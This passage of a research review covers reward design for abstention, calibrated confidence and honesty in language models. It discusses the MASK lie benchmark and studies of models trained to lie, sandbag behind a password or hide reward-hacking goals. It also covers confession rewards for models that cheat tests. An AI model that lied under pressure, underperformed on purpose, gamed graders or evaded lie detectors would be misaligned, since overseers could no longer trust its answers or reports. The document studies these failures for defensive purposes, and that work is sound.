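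The correction sharpens the contrast between easy and hard questions, but it pushes harder towards abstention in the groups that Gao and colleagues hold responsible for the trap. Pan and colleagues saw no collapse, but they trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions. The benefit is also hard to distinguish from chance. On AbstentionBench, the broad test of unanswerable questions, their Llama model beat one trained with the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, measured by a combination of abstention precision and recall. A method with no effect would do at least that well about a third of the time. In the abstract, they claim the best results in five of six categories, but they reach that count only by combining two models and including ties. A correction at 0.3 of full strength did worse than either no correction or the full one, which suggests that results vary between single training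 runs by as much as the reported gains.

### Why the pull towards the original model fails

The KL penalty should in principle stop a model from drifting into total refusal, because the original model answered most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show why it may not. They describe the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers a question with probability *p*, and *v* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Training changes *v* in proportion to

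*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *v*₀ is the value in the original model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)*q* − λ, is the expected gain from answering. The last part is the pull back towards the original model. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies both, and it goes to zero as the model stops answering.

Suppose the original model answers 88% of the time, so that *v*₀ is about 2 and the factor is 0.106. If *p* falls to 0.1%, *v* is about −6.9 and the factor is 0.001. Both forces are then about 100 times weaker for the same value in the bracket. The pull back is also much weaker than the push towards abstention. With β = 0.01, the pull is 0.01 × 8.9, or 0.09, while the push is 3.4 for a question with a 20% chance of success and λ = 4.5.

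A model should refuse that question, so the drift does no harm there, but it does harm when the same parameters control the gate for other questions. Suppose the model gets half its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, the expected reward for answering is +0.45 on the easy half and −3.4 on the hard half, an average of −1.48. Training will therefore lower a parameter that makes the model more likely to answer every question, and the model will stop answering the easy questions along with the hard ones. By then the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero for the easy questions too, so the training signal to start answering them again is weak.

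Che and colleagues prove that the collapse needs three conditions, and that removing any of them prevents it in the class of models they analyse:

- answering every question loses points on average, or in other words average accuracy is below the threshold;
- the gate for all questions depends on a shared signal with a limited range, so that the model can't adjust each question separately;
- abstention is an action that the model chooses during training.

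A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress. The gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* units of training. The model can eventually escape by learning to favour the questions it gets right, but this may take far longer than a normal training run.

The first condition may explain why the same reward worked for Wei and colleagues and failed for Gao and colleagues. With documents, Llama initially answered 49% of CRAG questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, so answering earned points on average. On NaturalQuestions, it initially answered 39% correctly and 55% incorrectly. Che and colleagues likewise suggest that curated or document-supported training data may not meet the condition. These figures fit the explanation, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, including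 their training data.

### How normalisation moves the threshold

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a further problem when answers have become rare. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. In general, it is ±√(*G* − 1) for a group of size *G* with one answer. The answer's average advantage is therefore proportional to 2*q* − 1, which changes sign at *q* = 1/2.

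For the earlier question with a 60% chance of success, an answer loses 1.2 points on average when λ = 4.5, so the model should abstain. But in these sparse groups the average advantage of answering is 0.2 × 2.65, or +0.53, so training makes the answer more likely. The same happens for every question with a chance of success between 50% and 82%, because the algorithm behaves as if the penalty were 1 instead of the 4.5 the developer set.

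When answers are common, normalisation changes the size of the push but not its direction, and training discourages answers to the same questions. The two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/*G*. How often the model answers these questions therefore depends on the group size, which developers normally choose based on how much computation it requires. TruthRL, KARL's baseline and TIAR all used λ = 1, which avoids the problem because the intended threshold is already 1/2. Some training systems replace groups in which every reward is equal with new samples. According to Che and colleagues, this doesn't help because it leaves the expected effect of the reward per sampled answer unchanged.

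### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, in three runs with different random seeds. They restricted the first fragment of each response to either "answer" or "refuse" so they could measure the exact probability of answering. They also used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out this normalisation as the cause of any collapse.

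Che and colleagues followed 500 questions, kept out of training, that the model could answer well. The model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet it had kept the knowledge, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when they forced it to answer.

A matched control removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong and left everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is good evidence that the reward signal from hard questions made the model abstain on easy ones. After the collapse, the reward gradient measured zero and the gradient of the KL penalty on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

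The single run at 7 billion parameters started differently because the model already declined about half of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, and the median returned to 1.0, although the average reached only 0.65. The late recovery fits the theory, but one run can't show how long such a plateau usually lasts.

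### Moving abstention out of training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to stop offering abstention during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence *c*, and the reward has two parts:

reward = α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − *c*)²

The second part is 1 minus the Brier score. Its gradient with respect to *c* is 2(*q* − *c*), which has no factor that vanishes as the model becomes cautious, so it always pushes up a confidence report that is too low. The correctness part has to weigh more than the Brier part (α above 1) so that the model can't earn more reward by giving worse answers and honestly reporting low confidence in them. The system abstains only in use, by withholding any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), so an operator can change the penalty λ without retraining the model.

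In three runs with α = 2 and the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22, and its coverage, the share of questions that cleared the threshold, rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model, which was run once, ended with 94% accuracy, 98% coverage and a Brier score of 0.05.

The proofs cover much simpler systems than ordinary language models. The main theorem concerns a gate with four parameters, and its extension to whole text sequences requires separate parameters for answers and refusals, which ordinary models don't have. The experiments do show a collapse in ordinary models, but only in one family and on training questions that Che and colleagues selected to meet the first condition. The models also had to choose between answering and refusing at the first fragment of the response. Models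 that can refuse in their own words, at any point in a response, may behave differently.

In these runs, a linear readout trained alongside the model computed its confidence from the internal activations at the end of the question. Che and colleagues did not test whether the same reward works when a model states its confidence in words, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the repair. They cite evidence that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

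## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A model that abstains below a fixed threshold gives every user the same trade-off between errors and missing answers. If it states a probability instead, each user can choose their own threshold. A doctor might ignore anything below 95%, while someone looking for leads might read everything above 20%. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 by imitation to predict how likely a given answer was to be right. Later researchers used reinforcement learning with a scoring rule as the only reward, so training did not favor correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which rewards both correct answers and calibrated confidence.

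### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Under RLCR, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, describes what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary correctness-only reward, and the second is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

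If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by setting *q* equal to *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², so it also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose "Canberra" has a 60% chance of being right and "Sydney" 30%. If the model states these probabilities accurately, its average reward is 0.36 for "Canberra" and 0.09 for "Sydney". Claiming 100% confidence in "Canberra" lowers the average reward for that answer to 0.20.

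In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a family of confidence rewards, including RLCR's, amounts to averaging the three-way rewards for abstention over different answering thresholds. A stated confidence of 70% counts as answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. RLCR gives a threshold *t* the weight 2(1 − *t*), so low thresholds count most.

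### Why log loss fails

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule. It charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Combined with a correctness reward of 1, accurate reporting earns on average

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.6, this comes to about −0.07, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores exactly 0. The model therefore does better by giving such an answer than by making an honest attempt whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

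The problem arises from how heavily a scoring rule penalizes unexpected outcomes. At 10% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. The difference of 0.80 is smaller than the correctness reward of 1, so a right answer still receives a higher total reward. Under log loss, the penalties are 2.30 and 0.11, a difference of 2.20, so a right answer receives a lower total reward than a wrong one. The difference never exceeds 1 for the Brier score, but for log loss it grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. For the same reason, the Brier term can't have a larger weight than the correctness term. If its weight is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than a real attempt when the chance of success is below 50%.

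Damani and colleagues confirmed the failure on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. With log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. When they trained with log loss on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, the model did not learn to do this, and its accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier score.

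Tan and colleagues found the failure on ordinary datasets too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards and measured its accuracy, in percent:

| Reward | Advanced mathematics: easy / medium / hard | HotpotQA, two sources removed: easy / medium / hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
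| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Correctness and log loss | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |

The middle column is the most worrying for a developer, because the model gave up selectively. With the doubled Brier score, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which a developer could mistake for ordinary task difficulty. The break-even points explain much of the pattern, since the model's accuracy on complete HotpotQA questions was around the 65% break-even point for log loss. They don't explain why Damani and colleagues' larger model kept trying on similar data with missing paragraphs. Reducing the weight on log loss to about 0.19 also prevented the problem. At that weight, the model still has an incentive to be right whenever its confidence is above 1 in 203.

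### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They trained a second copy of the model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate classifier of the same size to predict when this second copy was right. The other datasets in the table cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

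| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

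The 0.9-point difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about three points. The correctness-only model gave a confidence close to 100% almost every time, so its calibration error of 0.37 is just its error rate. It is a weak baseline because nothing in its training concerned confidence. The classifier is a fairer comparison. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it was worse at separating right from wrong answers on other datasets, and it requires running a second large model.

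Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of possible mistakes, its responses were less than half as long and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's 0.37. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its error only to 0.34. A model they trained with a three-way reward had a calibration error of 0.31 when required to answer every question. A reward for abstaining trains a model to estimate whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, but not how far above or below.

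For example, when asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the correctness-only model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. Both were wrong, as the winner was Annick Bricaud, but the RLCR model's low confidence gave the user a reason to distrust its answer.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems, where RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at nearly equal accuracy. The model's analyses of its own uncertainty were generic, so the researchers added a supervised warm-up. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more specific analyses for 500 solutions, and the model learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. The warm-up lowered calibration error from 0.10 to 0.08 on mathematics and from 0.25 to 0.18 on other subjects, but accuracy on other subjects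 fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The model had often found the right answer in its reasoning but then written an unrelated number in the answer field, which at first looked like forgetting. It had apparently picked up this habit from mathematics. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against it raised accuracy to 49.8%. Calibration error also rose, to 0.21, so the corrected model had a smaller advantage over plain RLCR than the original results suggested.

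### Calibration without discrimination

The model in the first section that always stated 62.5% was perfectly calibrated but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The correctness-only model came close to this on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which all the models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA got roughly 90% right. It stated between 85% and 100% confidence on every answer, which was close to its accuracy. Its calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR, and its Brier score was also better. But its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, while RLCR's was 0.73. On SimpleQA, where the correctness-only model got 12% right, its high stated confidence produced a calibration error of 0.88.

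RLCR also rewards discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its average reward is 0.36. If it states 90% on the first half and 30% on the second, its average reward is 0.45.

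Whether training finds this better policy depends on which confidence values the model samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three open models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples, and they also prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. A model that almost never states 30% confidence therefore gets little push to state it on the questions where it would be right.

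Researchers who trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR found that calibration error fell during training but AUROC did not rise. They concluded that the model had shifted probability among a few common confidence values without learning to distinguish right from wrong answers. That conclusion looks too strong, because in their own tests AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 before any training and 0.82 after RLCR. The trained model's confidence still changed too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

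Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage that gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence values:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives an estimated success rate.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between that success rate and its own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%.
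3. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence on all responses, but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones.

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR cut calibration error on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy rose by about two points, whereas Damani and colleagues' warm-up lowered it. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the original model's calibration error, from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, a decline that calibration error does not measure.

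*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes getting confidence from a differentiable readout instead of having the model state a number. Training can adjust the readout directly, without waiting for the model to sample a better value. The fix for abstention collapse described in the previous section also relied on a readout.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

A model's confidence in one answer doesn't show how confident it is in the alternatives. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question from the RLCR model. Its confidences in the different answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on other datasets, although only one answer could be right.

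In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. For a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

Puri and colleagues tested this on a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be valid at once. They compared the model's stated chance that at least one of its three diagnoses was valid with how often at least one was. The calibration error was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to list three answers without a reward for calibration. The lists contained 0.77 valid diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model, and took less than half as much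 text. However, the first diagnosis was valid only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so the method suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities better than one who wants a single best guess.

Multi-answer RLCR did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The calibration error of its top answer was 0.31, against 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 100%, as if one of them had to be right, but the correct answer was among them only 27% of the time. The reward favours a lower total in such cases, which leaves some probability that all three answers are wrong, but the model still tended towards 100% after training.

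### How far calibration carries over

Developers can't train a model on every subject users will ask about, so confidence that is accurate only on familiar questions is of limited use. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to improve calibration on unfamiliar questions by having the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong.

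The table compares results on datasets outside the training domain. Each cell gives calibration error, then AUROC. The test sets differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Study, model and training data | Correctness only | RLCR | RLCR with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.21, 0.68 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.49, 0.52 | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.66 (warm-up) |
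| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.18, 0.71 (CalibSFT) |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.54 (RL-ARC) |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.66 | 0.17, 0.69 (RL-ARC) |

RLCR reduced calibration error by 40% to 60% in every row, which is good evidence that some of the training carries over, but the remaining error is still large. Discrimination improved less. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC lowered calibration error but left AUROC at 0.54, barely above chance.

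Combining RL-ARC's two penalties also means that the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of about 48%. Understating confidence helps on unfamiliar subjects, where models tend to be overconfident, but it doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones. It probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the penalty on wrong answers produced a calibration error of 0.15 when Lee and Lee used it alone, and that penalty by itself doesn't change which stated confidence maximizes the reward. RL-ARC preserved accuracy better than RLCR, at 47.3% compared with 46.0% for Qwen2.5-7B outside mathematics.

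Averages over several datasets also hide errors in opposite directions. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.30 on CommonsenseQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA. It got 91% of CommonsenseQA right, so an error that large must come mainly from too little confidence. It got only 12% of SimpleQA right, so it must have been far too confident there. The model's confidence seems to have stayed too close to the level that suited its training data when questions were much easier or harder. Lowering its confidence on every question would reduce the error on SimpleQA but increase it on CommonsenseQA.

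### Words and single claims

People say "probably" more often than "70%". A scoring rule can reward words like "probably" only if the developer assigns each one a number. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to label its confidence in its answers as low, medium or high, and compared this with a version that gives probabilities to two decimal places. Both versions below include the CalibSFT stage.

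| | Mathematics: calibration error | AUROC | Other subjects: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Three labels can't separate answers as finely as a hundred values, so some loss is unavoidable, but it was small on unfamiliar subjects. Without CalibSFT, the labels had a lower calibration error than the hundred values on those subjects (0.24 against 0.33), though their AUROC was no better.

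Damani and colleagues describe LACIE, a 2024 method, as using a second model to act as the listener and judge how confident a response sounds, with the reward depending on that judgement. The method avoids assigning numbers to words and can cover tone as well as explicit labels, but it relies on the listener model judging confidence the way people do.

A single confidence score for a whole biography would not show which of its claims are doubtful. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 extension by Zhang and colleagues in which the model states its confidence in every sentence. A log-loss reward then compares that confidence with a judgement of whether the sentence is factually correct. The method puts calibration ahead of accuracy. The arithmetic above suggests that a model could get the best score by writing safe generalities, because a scoring rule on its own gives that score to any sentence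 whose truth or falsity is certain. A reward for precision alone favours short answers in much the same way. A sentence may also combine a true claim with a false one, and a single confidence score can't describe both.

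## Training models to report what they believe and what they did

Rewards for correctness and calibration depend on what is true, not on what the model believes, so they penalise sincere mistakes and lies alike. They also require someone to know the right answer, and often nobody knows what a model did during a long task, or why. To train honesty directly, a developer needs evidence of what the model believes or did, and a reward for reports that match that evidence.

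### Measuring lies with MASK

The MASK benchmark gets this evidence by questioning the same model with and without pressure. Ren and colleagues built each of its 1,500 examples around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. People wrote these prompts, because machine-written ones were poor and too similar.
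2. In separate conversations, a neutral prompt asks about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions follow. Only consistent answers count as a belief.
3. Another language model works out which value of the proposition each response asserts, and a program compares the values. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

When the pressure prompt supplied the relevant facts, Ren and colleagues skipped the second step and assumed that the model believed those facts. The prompts include requests to stand by a falsehood the model has already told, continue a misleading draft or invent statistics. Ren and colleagues left out prompts containing purported new evidence, since these might change the model's belief instead of leading it to contradict that belief. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdicts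 agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time.

An evasive reply does not count as a lie, and neither does a false statement from a model with no consistent belief. The table shows five of the models Ren and colleagues tested. Its last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out cases in which a model neither lied nor was explicitly honest.

| | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy of beliefs | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
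|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, measured as the share of examples without a lie, fell (−0.60). The negative correlation arises partly because smaller models know less. The smallest Llama model, for example, rarely lies because it rarely has a belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as failure, the correlation disappeared. In a post about the benchmark,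 they therefore say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similarly accurate beliefs but lie at very different rates, which suggests that later training matters more than knowledge in how often a model lies. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in ten attempts on 42.1% of the examples.

Ren and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing lies in small Llama 2 models, neither of which came close to eliminating them. A general instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter one. The other method trained a small set of added weights to move the model's internal activations towards those it produces when told to be honest, and raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively.

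### Newer results and the problem of role-play

Since then, a few developers have reported MASK results for models they trained to be honest. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that training the model to be honest reduces deception. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), another language model judges how serious any undesirable behaviour is during reinforcement learning, and the reward falls accordingly. On a modified version of MASK, the rate of lying was 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20.

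xAI suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement. This is a little odd, because MASK often applies its pressure through instructions, and the same document blames better instruction-following for a rise in misuse when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encourages it. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honesty penalty, because the two models differ in many other respects.

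xAI reported much lower rates for later models, 0.67% in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and 1.90% in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, but these aren't comparable with the earlier rates because xAI had changed the grading. A response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously aware that it is playing a role. The figures therefore don't show how much of the drop from 27% came from training.

The change addresses a real weakness in MASK, which counts a contradiction as a lie on the assumption that its scenarios imply an intent to mislead, but doesn't check for that intent. A model that plays a dishonest press officer may be following instructions without trying to deceive the person who wrote them. But a press statement can mislead the public even if everyone who helped write it knows it is false. Whether such a response should count as dishonest therefore depends on who will read it, which a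 grader who looks only for signs of role-play will miss.

An independent preview from 2026, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, reports results for seven newer models. Most followed the old pattern of high accuracy and at least as much lying as their training computation would predict. Two were considerably more honest than the trend implied and were also among the most accurate. The preview is weak evidence because it leaves the models' names and scores for a later post, but it suggests that a capable model does not have to lie more.

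### Fine-tuning dishonest models

MASK measures how often a model lies, but a developer also needs to know whether honesty training works in situations the training did not cover. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic with five settings in which a Claude model gives false answers. They used the ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two settings and a model that researchers had trained to lie or hide something in the other three.

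| Setting | Model | Dishonest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Contradicts known or supplied facts when given a role |
| Harm pressure | Ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Answers multiple-choice questions wrongly if the user implies a harmful purpose |
| Password lock | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained further | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
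| Secret constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained further | Obeys an encrypted instruction but denies knowing about it |
| Hidden goal | Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained further | Exploits biases in the models that score its answers, such as a taste for chocolate in recipes, but denies this |

The training could not use any labels or examples from these settings. This restriction is severe but sensible, because honesty training is most useful where people can't check the answers themselves. If developers already had correct labels for a model's hidden goals, they wouldn't need the model to report those goals.

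The training data came from about 10,000 harmful system prompts, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote. One of them casts the model as a car expert and tells it to play down dangerous faults. Wang and colleagues then built two kinds of example:

- In "goals" examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and it admits that it does.
- In "follow-up" examples, the model has already told a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. The user asks whether that advice was honest, and the model admits that it was not.

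Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote the honest replies, with an added instruction to be truthful. Supervised fine-tuning on an equal mix of both kinds raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Combining this fine-tuning with a prompt describing a special mode in which the model would write only completely honest text raised the rate to 65%.

Extra training of any kind might make a model forget a recently learned habit of lying. To check this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty training had a clearly larger effect, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. But the "goals" examples resemble the MASK setting, which makes MASK a weaker test of whether honesty carries over to new situations.

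The combined method reached or came close to 80% in the MASK, harm-pressure and secret-constraint settings. The model that had denied knowing about any secret constraint now decoded it and said it had been told to treat each moment like high drama. In the password-lock setting, the method recovered 58% of the performance the model shows with the password. Progress was weakest in the hidden-goal setting, where fine-tuning alone produced honest answers 36% of the time and prompting alone did so 10% of the time.

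Someone auditing a model before release may do almost as well without honesty training, by asking each question several times. In the hidden-goal setting, Wang and colleagues used an honesty prompt to ask an untrained model each question four times. At least one of the four answers was honest roughly as often as a single answer was with their best method. This helps only if the auditor can tell which answer is true, for example by testing whether the model adds chocolate to recipes.

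Other approaches did worse. Wang and colleagues tried to train a separate "honest-only" character that would keep the model's knowledge but not its dishonest habits. The character still lied sometimes, and training it also made the ordinary assistant more honest, so the two were not fully separate. Adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal activations helped somewhat, but less than fine-tuning did.

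### Whether the models were lying

All of this assumes that the models believed the opposite of what they said. That assumption is fairly safe for MASK and harm pressure, because the unmodified model answers correctly once the pressure is gone. It is less safe for models trained to give false answers. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. According to *Did you lie?*, it may instead have come to believe the new claim, or learned to produce it as a reflex.

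*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of openly available models and finds that many models trained to lie fail this requirement. This makes earlier successes and failures at detecting their lies hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge similar doubts about their password-locked model. When they had it write the user's next message, the imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. This suggests that the model had some knowledge of its errors, but far from perfect knowledge. Results for the hidden goal are even harder to interpret, because it is unclear how well any model can know its own goals. A low honesty rate there could partly mean that the model has little to report.

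Wang and colleagues also asked models whether their own statements were false. Even without honesty training, the models' answers separated true statements from false ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method raised it to 0.88. Training a model to tell a lie therefore did not reliably train it to defend the lie when asked about it in another context.

Using such a detector, or one that reads the model's internal activations, as a training reward does not necessarily make the model honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* warns that the model may learn to evade the detector, and Anthropic points out that it may learn to conceal things without asserting anything false.

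### A separate reward for confessing

Honesty fine-tuning depends on example confessions written in advance. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to reward confessions during reinforcement learning. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a report. The model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, states whether its answer met each one and explains why. It also lists any uncertainties, conflicts or judgement calls. Another language model scores the report only for honesty, and nothing admitted in the report lowers the reward for the main answer.

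The separation changes what the model gains from admitting a fault. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted, and earns one point for it. An accepted report earns another point. If the judge always accepts a true admission and accepts a false denial half the time, the average totals are:

| | Cheats and admits it | Cheats and denies it |
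|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 2 | 1.5 |
| An admission cancels the task reward | 1 | 1.5 |

When the model's report is rewarded separately from the task, the model gets more reward by admitting the fault. If admitting it meant losing the task reward, the model would get more reward by denying it, and training would teach it to hide its cheating.

A model able to fool the judge of its answers could also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that the second judge is fallible, but argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn its approval. On a hard programming task, a model may have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of getting a fake one past the grader, so faking earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model only has to show how it cheated. Even if a denial would succeed half the time, a true admission earns more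 reward on average as long as its chance of acceptance is above 50%. The judge's task is also easier, because checking one admitted fault takes less skill than searching an answer for every possible fault.

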